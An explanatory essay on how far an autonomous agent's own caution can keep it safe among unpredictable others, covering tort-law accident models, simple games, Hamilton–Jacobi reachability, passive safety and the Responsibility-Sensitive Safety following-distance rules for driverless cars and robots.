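# The safety of an autonomous agent among others that act unpredictably

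## What it means for one agent's caution to be enough

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot, or software that edits code without a person approving each step. Most such agents work among people and other artificial agents that they do not control. A designer can make an agent as careful as money and engineering allow, but that care may not keep people from harm, because many harms, such as collisions, depend on what two or more parties do together. Here, *harmful interactions* are harms of this kind, and *unilateral caution* is safe conduct that an agent maintains whatever the others do. How much does unilateral caution reduce the risk of harmful interactions, and when is it enough without help from the others?

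A careful driver is approaching a crossing as another driver comes out of a side road without looking. If the careful driver takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 from 30 km/h. If the other car pulls out 15 metres ahead, the careful driver avoids a crash by having already slowed to 30. If it pulls out 5 metres ahead, they crash either way, but having slowed to 30 reduces the impact speed from 50 km/h to about 27. Even if the careful driver has already stopped, the other car can still hit them.

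*A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* (Cirace, 1992) discusses *Jackson v. Leach*, a 1931 Maryland case about a crash at an intersection. Sixty feet before the intersection, driving at fifteen to twenty miles an hour, the plaintiff looked along the other street, saw 180 feet of empty road, and drove on without looking again. The other car must have been going roughly three times as fast to reach the intersection at the same moment. The court held that the plaintiff had no duty to look twice, since only an unlawfully driven car could have got there in time. The ruling settled who was to blame but left open the defendant's argument that a second look would have prevented the crash. Cirace thinks the case should be decided the other way because drivers are uncertain about each other, so when extra care takes little effort, they should take more of it than the law would require if everyone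 were reliably careful.

### Who the other agent is

Unpredictable agents and reckless ones call for different responses, though people often use the two words for the same complaint about other drivers. An *unpredictable* agent is one whose next act is hard to forecast. A child on a kerb is unpredictable without meaning any harm, and the sensible response is to leave room for the range of things the child might do, or to estimate how likely each one is.

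A *reckless* agent is indifferent to risk but may be easy to predict, like a driver who runs the same red light every evening. This regularity makes recklessness measurable, at least roughly. In *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, Levitt and Porter (2001) used only records of fatal crashes, mainly two-car crashes, and estimated that drivers with alcohol in their blood were seven times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash, and legally drunk drivers thirteen times as likely. (Drunkenness is only a stand-in for recklessness, since a drunk driver may care about risk but judge it badly.) *Drinking-and-driving in the United States* applies the same method to data from 1983 to 2017 and finds that the relative risk has since risen, possibly because newer technology has improved safety more for sober drivers than for drunk ones.

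An *adversarial* agent is trying to cause harm. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what it will do, because it can look for a situation the careful agent has not prepared for. The natural response is to prepare for the worst it could do.

Finally, an *adaptive* agent changes its behaviour in response to the agent it is dealing with. Agents of the other kinds can also be adaptive, whether they are reckless or considerate. A commuter who has met the same driverless cars every morning for a year probably drives differently near them than on the first day. So a designer cannot judge a new style of driving by assuming that everyone else will behave as before.

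### The accident model

According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, the first formal economic model of accidents came from Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. Brown gave injurer and victim symmetric roles, and in FindLaw's summary, the expected harm depends on the care that both take. If x is the care one agent takes and y is the care the other takes, then p(x, y) is the probability that their encounter ends in harm.

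Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, defines *unilateral* accidents as those in which only the injurer's actions affect the losses, so p depends on x alone. His examples are a water main that bursts and floods a basement, a plane that crashes into a house, and a surgeon who performs the wrong procedure on an unconscious patient. Classifying an accident as unilateral is mostly a judgement about cost. Shavell concedes that the patient could have hired a second surgeon to watch the first, but not at a reasonable price. In *bilateral* accidents, which include most road crashes, both sides' conduct affects the losses, and p falls as either x or y rises.

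One side's care can be enough even in a bilateral accident. Cirace divides these accidents further. In an *alternative care* accident, either party could have prevented the harm without the other. In one Tennessee case, for example, a motorcyclist shot out of a private road and died under a bus doing 73.5 miles an hour where the limit was 65. In a *joint care* accident, the cheapest way to prevent the harm requires something from both parties. Cirace's example, with invented prices, is a railway whose engines threw sparks onto a neighbour's stacks of flax. A very good spark arrester, at $110, protects the flax wherever it stands. Moving the flax back 200 feet, at $100, protects it even if the engine has no arrester. The cheapest protection combines an ordinary arrester with moving the flax back 100 feet, which costs the two parties $75 in total.

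An economist picks the $75 option. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the usual formulation, in which the aim is to minimise x + y + p(x, y)h, where x and y now stand for money spent on care and h for the size of the harm. The railway that wants to be safe whatever its neighbour does has a different aim, and pays $35 more than the efficient total to avoid relying on anyone. It can do that only because the $110 device exists. Shavell notes that the older idea of a "least-cost avoider" (the party who can prevent the accident more cheaply, and who alone should take care) assumes that each side has some amount of care that is "by itself sufficient". With many harms, neither side can prevent the accident alone.

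The model carries over to driverless cars with little change. In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2019) assume that more care by either vehicle reduces both the probability and the severity of a crash. For the driverless car, care means the quality of its sensors, which the manufacturer chooses. For human drivers, it can mean how much following distance they keep relative to their reaction time. If a tenth of cars are driverless and cars mix randomly, 18% of all encounters pair a driverless car with a human driver and only 1% pair two driverless cars. So 90% of a driverless car's encounters are with human drivers, whose level of care, y, its manufacturer did not choose.

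p does not account for how often encounters happen. Shavell multiplies expected losses by each side's level of activity, so a fleet that halves its risk per crossing and triples its mileage has more crashes than before. An agent can always reach zero risk by not operating at all, so any useful question about caution has to be about an agent that still does its job.

### Three tests

"Does caution work?" turns out to be three questions, and an agent can pass one of them while failing another.

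- **Direct effect.** Does more x lower p at every y? This asks what happens when one agent becomes more careful and the others do not change.
- **Sufficiency.** Is p below a stated limit even at the worst y under consideration? If so, the agent's own care is enough.
- **Induced effect.** Does y fall when x rises? Other people may alter their conduct because the agent has become more careful.

An invented example shows how they come apart. The table gives crashes per million crossings, and the limit is 10.

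| | Other driver careful | Other driver inattentive | Other driver reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes little care | 4 | 40 | 200 |
| Agent takes great care | 1 | 8 | 60 |

The lower number in every column is much smaller than the upper one, so the direct effect is favourable. But the agent's caution is not sufficient, because against a reckless driver it still has 60 crashes per million, six times the limit. If the reckless column is removed, the same agent passes, with 8 crashes per million. Whether caution is sufficient therefore depends on the list of things others might do, and much of the argument about autonomous agents is about what belongs on that list.

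Whether one agent's caution is enough also depends on whether the limit applies to the worst case or to the average. If 90% of other drivers are careful, 9% inattentive and 1% reckless, great care by the agent lowers the average from 9.2 to about 2.2 crashes per million. That is well under the limit of 10, though the reckless 1% account for more than a quarter of the remaining crashes.

Textbook models assume that the direct effect of care is favourable, but on the road this needs checking. A car that brakes hard at every shadow is careful in a sense, but with a tailgater behind it, p may well go up. "Care" has to mean conduct that lowers the risk across the situations the agent meets, and whether a particular cautious habit does so is an empirical question.

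The induced effect is the awkward one. If y depends on x, the total change in risk is

dp/dx = ∂p/∂x + (∂p/∂y)(dy/dx)

where the first term is the direct effect and the second the induced effect. Both partial derivatives are negative in a bilateral accident. So if others become less careful as the agent becomes more careful (dy/dx below zero), the second term is positive and eats into the gain. In the table, suppose the agent moves from little care to great care and the drivers around it slip from careful to inattentive. The direct effect is a fall from 4 to 1, the induced effect a rise from 1 to 8, and risk has doubled even though every column improved.

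Suppose the risk p is proportional to e^(−ax−by), where x is the agent's care and y is the others' care, so that each unit of either kind cuts the risk by a constant proportion. Then dp/dx = −p(a + b·dy/dx), so more caution by the agent raises the risk only if y drops by more than a/b for each unit increase in x. If the two kinds of care are equally effective, the others' care must fall by more than the agent's rises. A smaller drop offsets only part of the improvement. If others become more careful around a careful agent, the risk falls further than it would from the agent's care alone.

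It is not yet clear whether human drivers take more or less care around driverless cars. Di and colleagues find in simulations that human drivers may take less care once they perceive the road as safer, a pattern economists call moral hazard. Observations of real traffic are more mixed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports studies in which people leave a shorter gap, in seconds, behind a driverless car than behind a human driver, but also drive more steadily and have more time until impact at current speeds. Among the studies that *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews, one also finds shorter gaps, while another finds lower crash risk when some of the cars are driverless. Shorter gaps look like less care but steadier driving looks like more, so a single number y seems too crude to describe how careful drivers are. These studies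 also don't show how people drive after years of exposure to driverless cars. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that data following human drivers over time, at different shares of driverless cars, do not exist at scale.

### What the other driver will do: a small game

The tests take y as given or let it drift. In game theory, we try to work out y from what the other agent wants. Suppose each of the two drivers at the crossing can wait or go. In each cell below, the agent's payoff comes first and the other driver's second.

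| | Other waits | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Agent goes | 3, 1 | −100, −100 |

Going first is best, letting the other through costs a little time, both hesitating costs more, and a crash is a disaster. A *strategy* is a plan for what to do; here it is just "wait" or "go". A *best response* is the strategy that pays most given what the other does: go if the other waits, wait if the other goes. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which everybody is already playing a best response, so that nobody gains by changing alone. This game has two obvious ones, in which one driver goes and the other waits, and the theory does not say which driver gets to go. (There is a third, in which each driver goes at random about 3% of the time. Neither gains by changing, and they crash about once in 1,200 crossings. An equilibrium need not be safe.)

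A *maximin strategy* is to pick the action whose worst outcome is best, regardless of what the other agent wants. The worst outcome of going is −100 and the worst outcome of waiting is 0, so the maximin strategy is to wait. *Minmax and Maxmin*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, calls the guaranteed payoff the "safety level" and suggests this strategy for a conservative or paranoid agent. If both drivers are conservative, both wait, though either would have done better by going while the other waited.

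An agent can rely on an equilibrium only if it is right about the other driver's payoffs. If the other driver is reckless and values a crash at 3 instead of −100, going is their best response whatever the agent does. An agent that counted on the equilibrium in which the other driver waits will then crash, while one that played maximin will lose a few seconds. Maximin works well in this game because waiting rules out a collision. No action did so in the table of crossings, where the agent's best worst case was still 60 crashes per million, so the best available guarantee can fall well short of being enough.

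In Shavell's model, each party takes the behaviour of others as given, as if everyone chose at once. But a manufacturer decides how its cars will drive before the people around them can react, so Di and colleagues model the manufacturer as moving first and human drivers as responding. dy/dx has meaning because the moves happen in this order.

### Five views

Five views of the problem have developed around these tests. The first is that an agent should plan for the worst that others can do and be judged by its worst result. The second is that the agent should never cause an accident, assuming that others behave within reasonable limits, as safe-distance rules for cars do. The third is that the agent should consider how others are likely to behave and accept a small chance of harm so that it can make progress. The fourth focuses on the induced effect, since others may take advantage of an agent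 they know to be cautious. The fifth is that safety depends on the whole system, including the roads, the rules and the other agents, so perfecting one agent's conduct may leave much of the risk in place.

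## The first view: plan against the worst that others can do

At the crossing, the maximin strategy was to wait, and the agent could work that out without any forecast. The payoff that such a strategy guarantees, called the maximin value, is

v = max over u of (min over w of r(u, w))

where u is the agent's action, w is the other's, and r is the agent's payoff.

A single calculation of this kind covers reckless, unpredictable and adversarial agents, because the agent needs to know only what others can do, not what they want or how often they do it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the imagined opponent can also stand for bad luck, since one of the possible events will be the worst for the action the agent has picked.

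The guarantee also covers the induced effect. If the agent's care keeps the risk below the limit for every y on the list, the limit still holds when people grow careless around the agent, because their new behavior is another y on the same list. Ordinary testing cannot establish that the limit holds for every y, because each simulation run checks only one course of events.

### From one choice to continuous motion

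A car doesn't choose once between waiting and going. It steers and brakes many times a second while others do the same, so a guarantee has to cover whole sequences of moves. Control theorists describe the situation at any instant by a *state* s, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and headings. The state changes at a rate that depends on both parties:

ds/dt = f(s, u, w)

The *backward reachable set* contains all collision states and every state from which the other party can force a collision within a given time, however well the agent responds. From any state outside the set, the agent can avoid a collision for at least that long.

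Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, trace their approach to Isaacs, who in *Differential Games* (1967) worked out the regions from which a pursuer can capture an evader. They treat the agent as the evader and everything it doesn't control as the pursuer. The pursuer chooses its move after seeing the evader's current move, but without knowing the evader's future moves. Mitchell and colleagues give the pursuer this advantage because they would rather overestimate the danger than underestimate it.

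Let g(s) be the agent's margin in state s, which is positive when the parties are apart and zero or less in a collision. Let G(s, T) be the smallest margin that the pursuer can force at some point in the next T seconds if both sides play as well as they can. If G is zero or less, the pursuer can force a collision. With no time left, G equals g. As T grows, G obeys

∂G/∂T = min(0, H), where H = max over u of (min over w of ∇G · f(s, u, w))

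Here ∇G lists how much the margin changes as each number in the state changes, so H is the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks under best play. H applies the maximin rule at every instant. Without the zero, the equation would count the evader as having escaped if it drove through the other car and out the far side. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the solution of this Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation determines the reachable set exactly.

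### A robot and a forklift in an aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot and a forklift share a long, straight aisle. The robot can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction and the forklift at up to 3 m/s, and for now both can change speed instantly. The state is then a single number, the gap z between them in metres. A gap of 1 metre or less counts as a collision.

1. The margin is g = z − 1.
2. The gap changes at the rate dz/dt = u + w, where u is the robot's speed away from the forklift and w is the forklift's speed away from the robot.
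3. Each extra metre of gap adds a metre of margin, so ∇G = 1. The robot's best move is u = 2 and the forklift's most dangerous move is w = −3, which gives H = −1.
4. The margin therefore falls by 1 metre for every second of lookahead, and G = z − 1 − T.
5. G reaches zero at z = 1 + T.

The forklift can force a collision within 5 seconds from any gap up to 6 metres, and within 30 seconds from any gap up to 31 metres. In an endless aisle, no gap is safe for ever. But limiting the forklift to 1.5 m/s raises H to +0.5, so the smaller of 0 and H is 0, and G stays at z − 1 however far ahead the robot looks. Every gap above 1 metre is then safe for ever, and the robot can do as it likes until the gap is nearly 1 metre, when it must retreat.

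Real machines can't change speed instantly, so the state has to include speed as well as the gap. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works through the case of a robot on a line that can accelerate at up to a in either direction. At speed v, the robot needs a distance of v²/2a to stop short of a fixed object. If the object is coming towards it at speed v₀, the robot needs (v + v₀)²/2a, because it has to stop and then back away as fast as the object approaches. If the object can move faster than the robot can reverse, no distance is enough. With a at 5 m/s², a robot moving at 10 m/s needs 10 metres for a fixed object and 22.5 metres for one approaching at 5 m/s.

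Each number added to the state makes the computation much larger. A grid with 100 points along each axis has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three dimensions interactively, and four or five slowly. Two aircraft at constant speed and altitude need only three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading, so they tested the method on air traffic records from northern California and Nevada. They treated each aircraft in a pair as a possible pursuer of the other. In about 1,600 cases, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

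That is a very good result for a method that assumes the worst of every pilot. But cruising aircraft have miles of room, so the worst that one can do to another seldom matters. It matters more often for pedestrians and cars, which routinely pass within a metre or two of each other.

*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) credits the method with finding the largest set of states in which a system can stay safe, but still gives the amount of computation it needs in high dimensions as its drawback. Because the set is already the largest, a better algorithm won't give the agent more room to move under the same assumptions. The designer can give it more room only by assuming that others can do less.

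### States with no way out

*The region of inevitable collision*, part of a textbook on planning, describes a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but neither steering nor braking can prevent a collision. Braking at 7 m/s², the vehicle needs 55 metres to stop. At 10 km/h it needs only about half a metre, so only slow vehicles can nearly ignore such states.

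Fraichard and Asama introduced the general idea in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). An *inevitable collision state* is one from which the robot will eventually collide with something, whatever path it takes. A safe robot must stay out of all these states. Fraichard later explained that this requires the robot to account for its own dynamics, the future movement of the objects around it, and, in general, the entire future rather than just the next few seconds.

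Fraichard then checked the collision-avoidance methods of robots that had worked in crowds against the requirements. The robots included the museum guides Rhino and Minerva and an automated wheelchair that had driven through the central station in Ulm. Every method failed at least one requirement. The guides' software treated walking people as stationary, and the wheelchair's software ignored any collision beyond a fixed time horizon. Yet the robots had run for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the people had done all the avoiding, and that the robots could have collided with people who were blind.

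Fraichard didn't test this, but the warning about evidence is fair. A clean record among attentive people measures p where y is high, but sufficiency depends on p at the worst y under consideration.

The boundary of these states also matters once a car is near it. A car that wrongly judges a crash to be unavoidable will prepare for impact when it could still have swerved, while a car that recognizes an unavoidable crash too late loses the chance to make it less severe. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) argues that the boundary also matters legally in Germany. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act has rules for "unavoidable" harm, and a car can follow them only if it can tell which harm is unavoidable.

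Avoiding collisions is harder when the robot doesn't know how others will move. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) model each moving object as a disc that grows at the object's top speed, and do the same for anything that might be hidden round a corner. A person 30 metres away who can run at 3 m/s could reach the robot's position in 10 seconds. Eventually the discs cover the whole floor, so no path stays clear for ever and even standing still is an inevitable collision state.

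(This is harsher than the pursuit game, in which the evader can react as the pursuer moves. The discs require a single path, fixed now, that avoids everything that might happen later.)

### At rest when the collision comes

Bouraine and colleagues concluded that absolute safety is impossible to guarantee in such settings, and that it is "better [to] guarantee less than guarantee nothing". They settled for guaranteeing *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. The term comes from *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, in which Maček, Vasquez and colleagues call a state passively safe if the vehicle has at least one braking manoeuvre that avoids collisions until it has stopped. Passive safety requires the robot to look ahead only as far as its own braking time.

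To keep the robot passively safe indefinitely, Bouraine and colleagues have it start at rest, which is passively safe by definition. At each time step, the robot accepts a new command only if the resulting movement is collision-free and leaves it with a collision-free way to brake. If no new command qualifies, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre it found earlier. That manoeuvre is still collision-free because it already allowed for everything the others could do in the meantime. If every moving object followed the same procedure, there would be no collisions, since at least one party to any collision must be moving.

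How much space does this take? Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, answer with proofs checked by a theorem prover. They assume only that others move continuously and no faster than a known speed V. A robot with speed v, braking power b and maximum acceleration A, which can take up to ε seconds to make its next decision, may speed up only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is more than

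v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the other party can travel while the robot brakes. The rest covers the delay before the next decision, during which the robot may be accelerating.

The table applies their conditions to a robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s², accelerate at 1 m/s² and decide every tenth of a second. The other agents are people who move at up to 2 m/s. The last row also assumes that these people react within half a second and can slow down at 2 m/s².

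| Guarantee | What the robot assumes about others | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never hits anything stationary | They don't move | 1.3 m |
| Passive safety | They have a known top speed | 3.6 m |
| Passive friendly safety | They also have a known reaction time and braking power | 5.6 m |

Passive safety reduces harm. If two cars are heading for each other at 50 km/h and one stops before they collide, the closing speed halves and the energy of the impact falls to a quarter. But a motorcyclist who rides into a stationary car at 50 km/h can still die, and the car still counts as passively safe, because passive safety limits only the harm an agent does by moving.

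Passive safety also lets an agent stop in dangerous places. Maček and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives onto a railway track. Passive safety allows this because the robot would have time to stop before the train hit it, even though the train might not have time to stop. Mitsch and colleagues say that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze", stopping where others can't avoid it.

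*Passive friendly safety* fixes this by requiring the agent to be able to stop and to leave the others enough room to stop before they reach it. In the formula of Mitsch and colleagues, the second requirement adds V²/2b₀ + τV, where b₀ is the others' braking power and τ is their reaction time. For the people in the table, this is 2 metres. For a train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s², it is about 550 metres, not counting the driver's reaction time, so a friendly robot would keep off the track unless it knew that the line was clear for at least that far.

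The extra room that passive friendly safety requires lets others prevent a collision by stopping, but the agent still relies on them to stop. Maček and colleagues propose the standard for places where others are also trying to avoid collisions. A driver looking at a phone may not react within any τ a designer would choose. If others fail to stop, Mitsch and colleagues blame them and still count the robot as safe. This is close to the second view, which bases its whole model on who causes an accident.

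### Boxed in on a motorway

On a busy motorway, a car can't even choose where to stop. Suppose it is travelling at 110 km/h with other cars in front, behind and 1.5 metres away on each side. If one of the cars alongside swerves in with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it closes the gap in just under 0.9 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² for that long moves the middle car back 2.6 metres relative to its neighbour, which is less than a car's length. Steering away takes the middle car towards the car on the other side, which could be swerving too.

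The maximin rule helps little in a case like this, because every action has a crash as its worst outcome and the rule can rank actions only by how bad the crash would be. A defender of the rule can say that the car should never have let itself be boxed in, and an agent can choose to hang back from a pack of traffic, but it can't stop other drivers from pulling up alongside. Avoiding states with no exit works well for walls and blind corners, but much less well when other people can close the exits.

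*Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Weng, Rao and colleagues, 2020), written partly by staff of the US road safety regulator, uses the boxed-in car to argue for a weaker assumption. It assumes that at most one of the surrounding road users is uncooperative, though the agent doesn't know which. Under this assumption, if the car in front brakes hard, the car behind will brake as well and the cars alongside won't make things worse. The agent can then play a separate two-player game against each neighbour and take the worst result as its measure of safety. This makes the computation fast enough to run in real time.

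This assumption fails when two or more neighbours do something dangerous at once. If each of four neighbours independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so at a given moment, at least one would do so about 4 times in 1,000, but two or more would do so only about 6 times in a million. Drivers' mistakes are not independent, however, because ice, fog or a load falling from a lorry can make everyone swerve at once, and the agent most needs its guarantee at those moments.

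### The robot that cannot find a path

A robot in a crowd may have the opposite problem, where it has a safe action but that action is to stand still. If it allows for every movement that every person could make, it may find no acceptable path and stop for as long as the crowd remains. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, a name from Trautman and Krause (2010). Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, observe that a crowd often creates so many inevitable collision states that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead accept some probability of collision, as the third view does.

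Passive safety reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the robot from the table holds a steady speed and people can break into a run at 3 m/s in any direction. With someone a metre away, the formula of Mitsch and colleagues allows the robot about 0.4 m/s, roughly a third of walking pace. With someone 30 centimetres away, as happens constantly in a crowded station, the robot can't move at all, because that person could reach it before its next decision.

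A frozen robot is a planning failure, and it can be a safety failure too, since other vehicles can hit a car that has stopped in moving traffic. People may also learn that they can make it stop, which is the concern of the fourth view. To address freezing, Mitsch and colleagues also proved that, under stated conditions, their safe robot can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the pursuit game for a similar purpose, computing the states from which a system can reach its goal despite the worst disturbances. Designers can use these results to identify where freezing won't happen, but few states are likely to qualify in a dense crowd where anyone may step in any direction.

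### Narrowing what others can do

Defenders of worst-case planning mostly reply that critics have picked an absurd worst case. People can't teleport, and cars can't turn on the spot. With strict enough limits on how others can move, even absolute safety becomes possible again. Bouraine and colleagues cite a proof that a robot on a flat surface can always avoid arbitrarily moving objects if its top speed is a large enough multiple of theirs. Few delivery robots are faster than a cyclist, however, and Bouraine and colleagues add that such conditions rarely hold in the real world.

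Another way to get the robot moving is to plan less far ahead. Some planners guarantee safety for only a few seconds and rely on finding a new plan before that time runs out. Fraichard objects that the robot may find out too late that every plan ends in a collision just past the horizon. The usual fix is to require every short plan to end in a manoeuvre the agent can keep up, so a car's plan might end with the car stopped and an aircraft's with the aircraft circling. For a car, this is passive safety again and has the same weaknesses.

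A robot can also plan with forecasts and still guard against the worst case. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) has the robot predict how pedestrians will move and fall back on passive safety when they do something else. The forecasts help the robot choose among the paths that allow it to stop in time, but they can't add paths to that set. Mitsch and colleagues have a variant for robots that can't see all round. The robot is responsible for avoiding collisions with whatever is in its field of view, and whoever runs into it from outside that field is responsible for the collision. Without this rule, someone close behind could force the robot to stop even when driving on would widen the gap.

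The pursuit game is pessimistic in ways that have nothing to do with physical limits. The pursuer sees the agent's current move, which is why *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still describes the resulting notion of safety as conservative. The game also lets anything uncertain jump to a new value at every instant, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is excessive. This is too pessimistic for things that change slowly, such as the grip of a wet road or a driver's tiredness.

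Even with all of this removed, the agent couldn't drive at normal speed on an ordinary two-lane road. Suppose oncoming cars do 50 km/h and pass the agent with 2 metres to spare. If the agent assumes only that they have a top speed, passive safety requires it to slow to about 3.5 km/h each time one goes by. Assuming a limit on sideways acceleration helps with the nearest cars. At 4 m/s², a car needs a full second to move 2 metres across, and a car 20 metres away will pass the agent sooner than that. But every oncoming car is at some point 30 metres away, where it has time to cross over and an agent doing 50 km/h can't stop before it arrives. To drive at normal speed, the agent has to assume that the other driver will stay in lane, which physics doesn't guarantee.

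## The second view: never cause the accident, and assume others behave within limits

Drivers on two-lane roads assume that oncoming cars will stay in their lane. If one crosses over, a court will normally blame only its driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases a model of safe driving, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), on this kind of judgement. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

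They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. A car in traffic, such as one boxed in on a motorway, has no such action. So they require only that a car never be part of the cause of an accident, and that it be careful enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of others.

The word "reasonable" comes from the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. Courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case, as the Maryland court did when it held that a driver need not look twice, but a car's software needs a definition in advance, in metres and seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a definition that agrees with how people read the law, lets a car drive briskly enough to be useful, and lets engineers prove that a car complies.

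Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because road testing is too slow. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours. Testing a car to that standard would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a clean record can mislead, because a car that fails once in a million hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through its first million without failing.

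RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't pull in front of others recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way unless others give it to you.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

### How far back to stay

Suppose two cars drive in a single lane and neither ever reverses. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The front car can brake at up to B. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. In the worst case, the front car immediately brakes at B while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time.

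1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then brakes at b and travels another (v_r + aρ)²/2b before it stops.
3. The front car travels v_f²/2B before it stops.
4. The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's:

d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If d comes out negative, any gap is safe.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so it could miss a collision before then. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, goes through the possible cases and shows that the gap is always smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, provided that b is less than B. Without that condition, the formula can fail. For example, if a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², and the response time is zero, the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. The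 rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they would collide.

In this example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car therefore covers up to 10.25 metres while it responds and up to 55.1 metres while it brakes, and the front car covers at least 25 metres. The safe distance is the difference, about 40 metres, or about two seconds of driving at that speed.

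The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes. The last column gives the traffic a lane could carry at 20 m/s if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 s | 34 m | 1,840 |
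| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m | 2,670 |

A car following at 40 metres is 5 metres too close if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, in which it accelerates during its response time, it hits the car ahead at about 23 km/h. If it held its speed during that time, it would stop with about 40 centimetres to spare. Assuming the worst about the rear car's own behaviour can therefore make up for some of the error in what was assumed about the front car.

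Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of B as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A larger B makes the model sound in more cases, because fewer drivers will brake harder than B. But it also makes driving more defensive, and with an infinite B, a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were parked. Better brakes or a quicker response let a car follow more closely without assuming anything more about the driver in front.

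### The proof

A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The *proper response* is what each car must then do. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than B.

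The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction, from one safe moment to the next:

1. A stationary rear car can't hit anyone from behind, and it may start only when the gap is safe.
2. Suppose the gap is safe at some moment. If it stays safe for ever, the cars never collide, because they would have to pass through a dangerous situation first.
3. If it doesn't stay safe, there is a first moment when it becomes dangerous. The rear car then responds properly, and the safe distance is long enough for that response to prevent a collision.
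4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car waits until the gap is safe. Either way, the cars are back at step 2.

Because the cycle can repeat forever, the guarantee has no time horizon. At least for two cars in one lane, this answers Fraichard's objection to planners that look only a few seconds ahead.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to check the model's safety along the lane. For cars going the same way, their proof relies on the fact that the rear car's stopping point is never beyond the front car's. They then converted the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, to test it in simulation.

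### Beside, across and out of sight

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes that two cars may drift towards each other during the response time and that both then straighten up. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both along the road and across it.

Assuming such limits solves the problem of oncoming traffic, which made worst-case planning unworkable. If two oncoming cars each accelerate sideways at up to 1 m/s² for half a second and then correct at 1 m/s² or more, each moves at most 25 centimetres towards the other. Adding 10 centimetres for ordinary wobble, they need a gap of 60 centimetres, so two metres is plenty for both to pass at full speed. The 60 centimetres are enough only if both drivers correct their drift.

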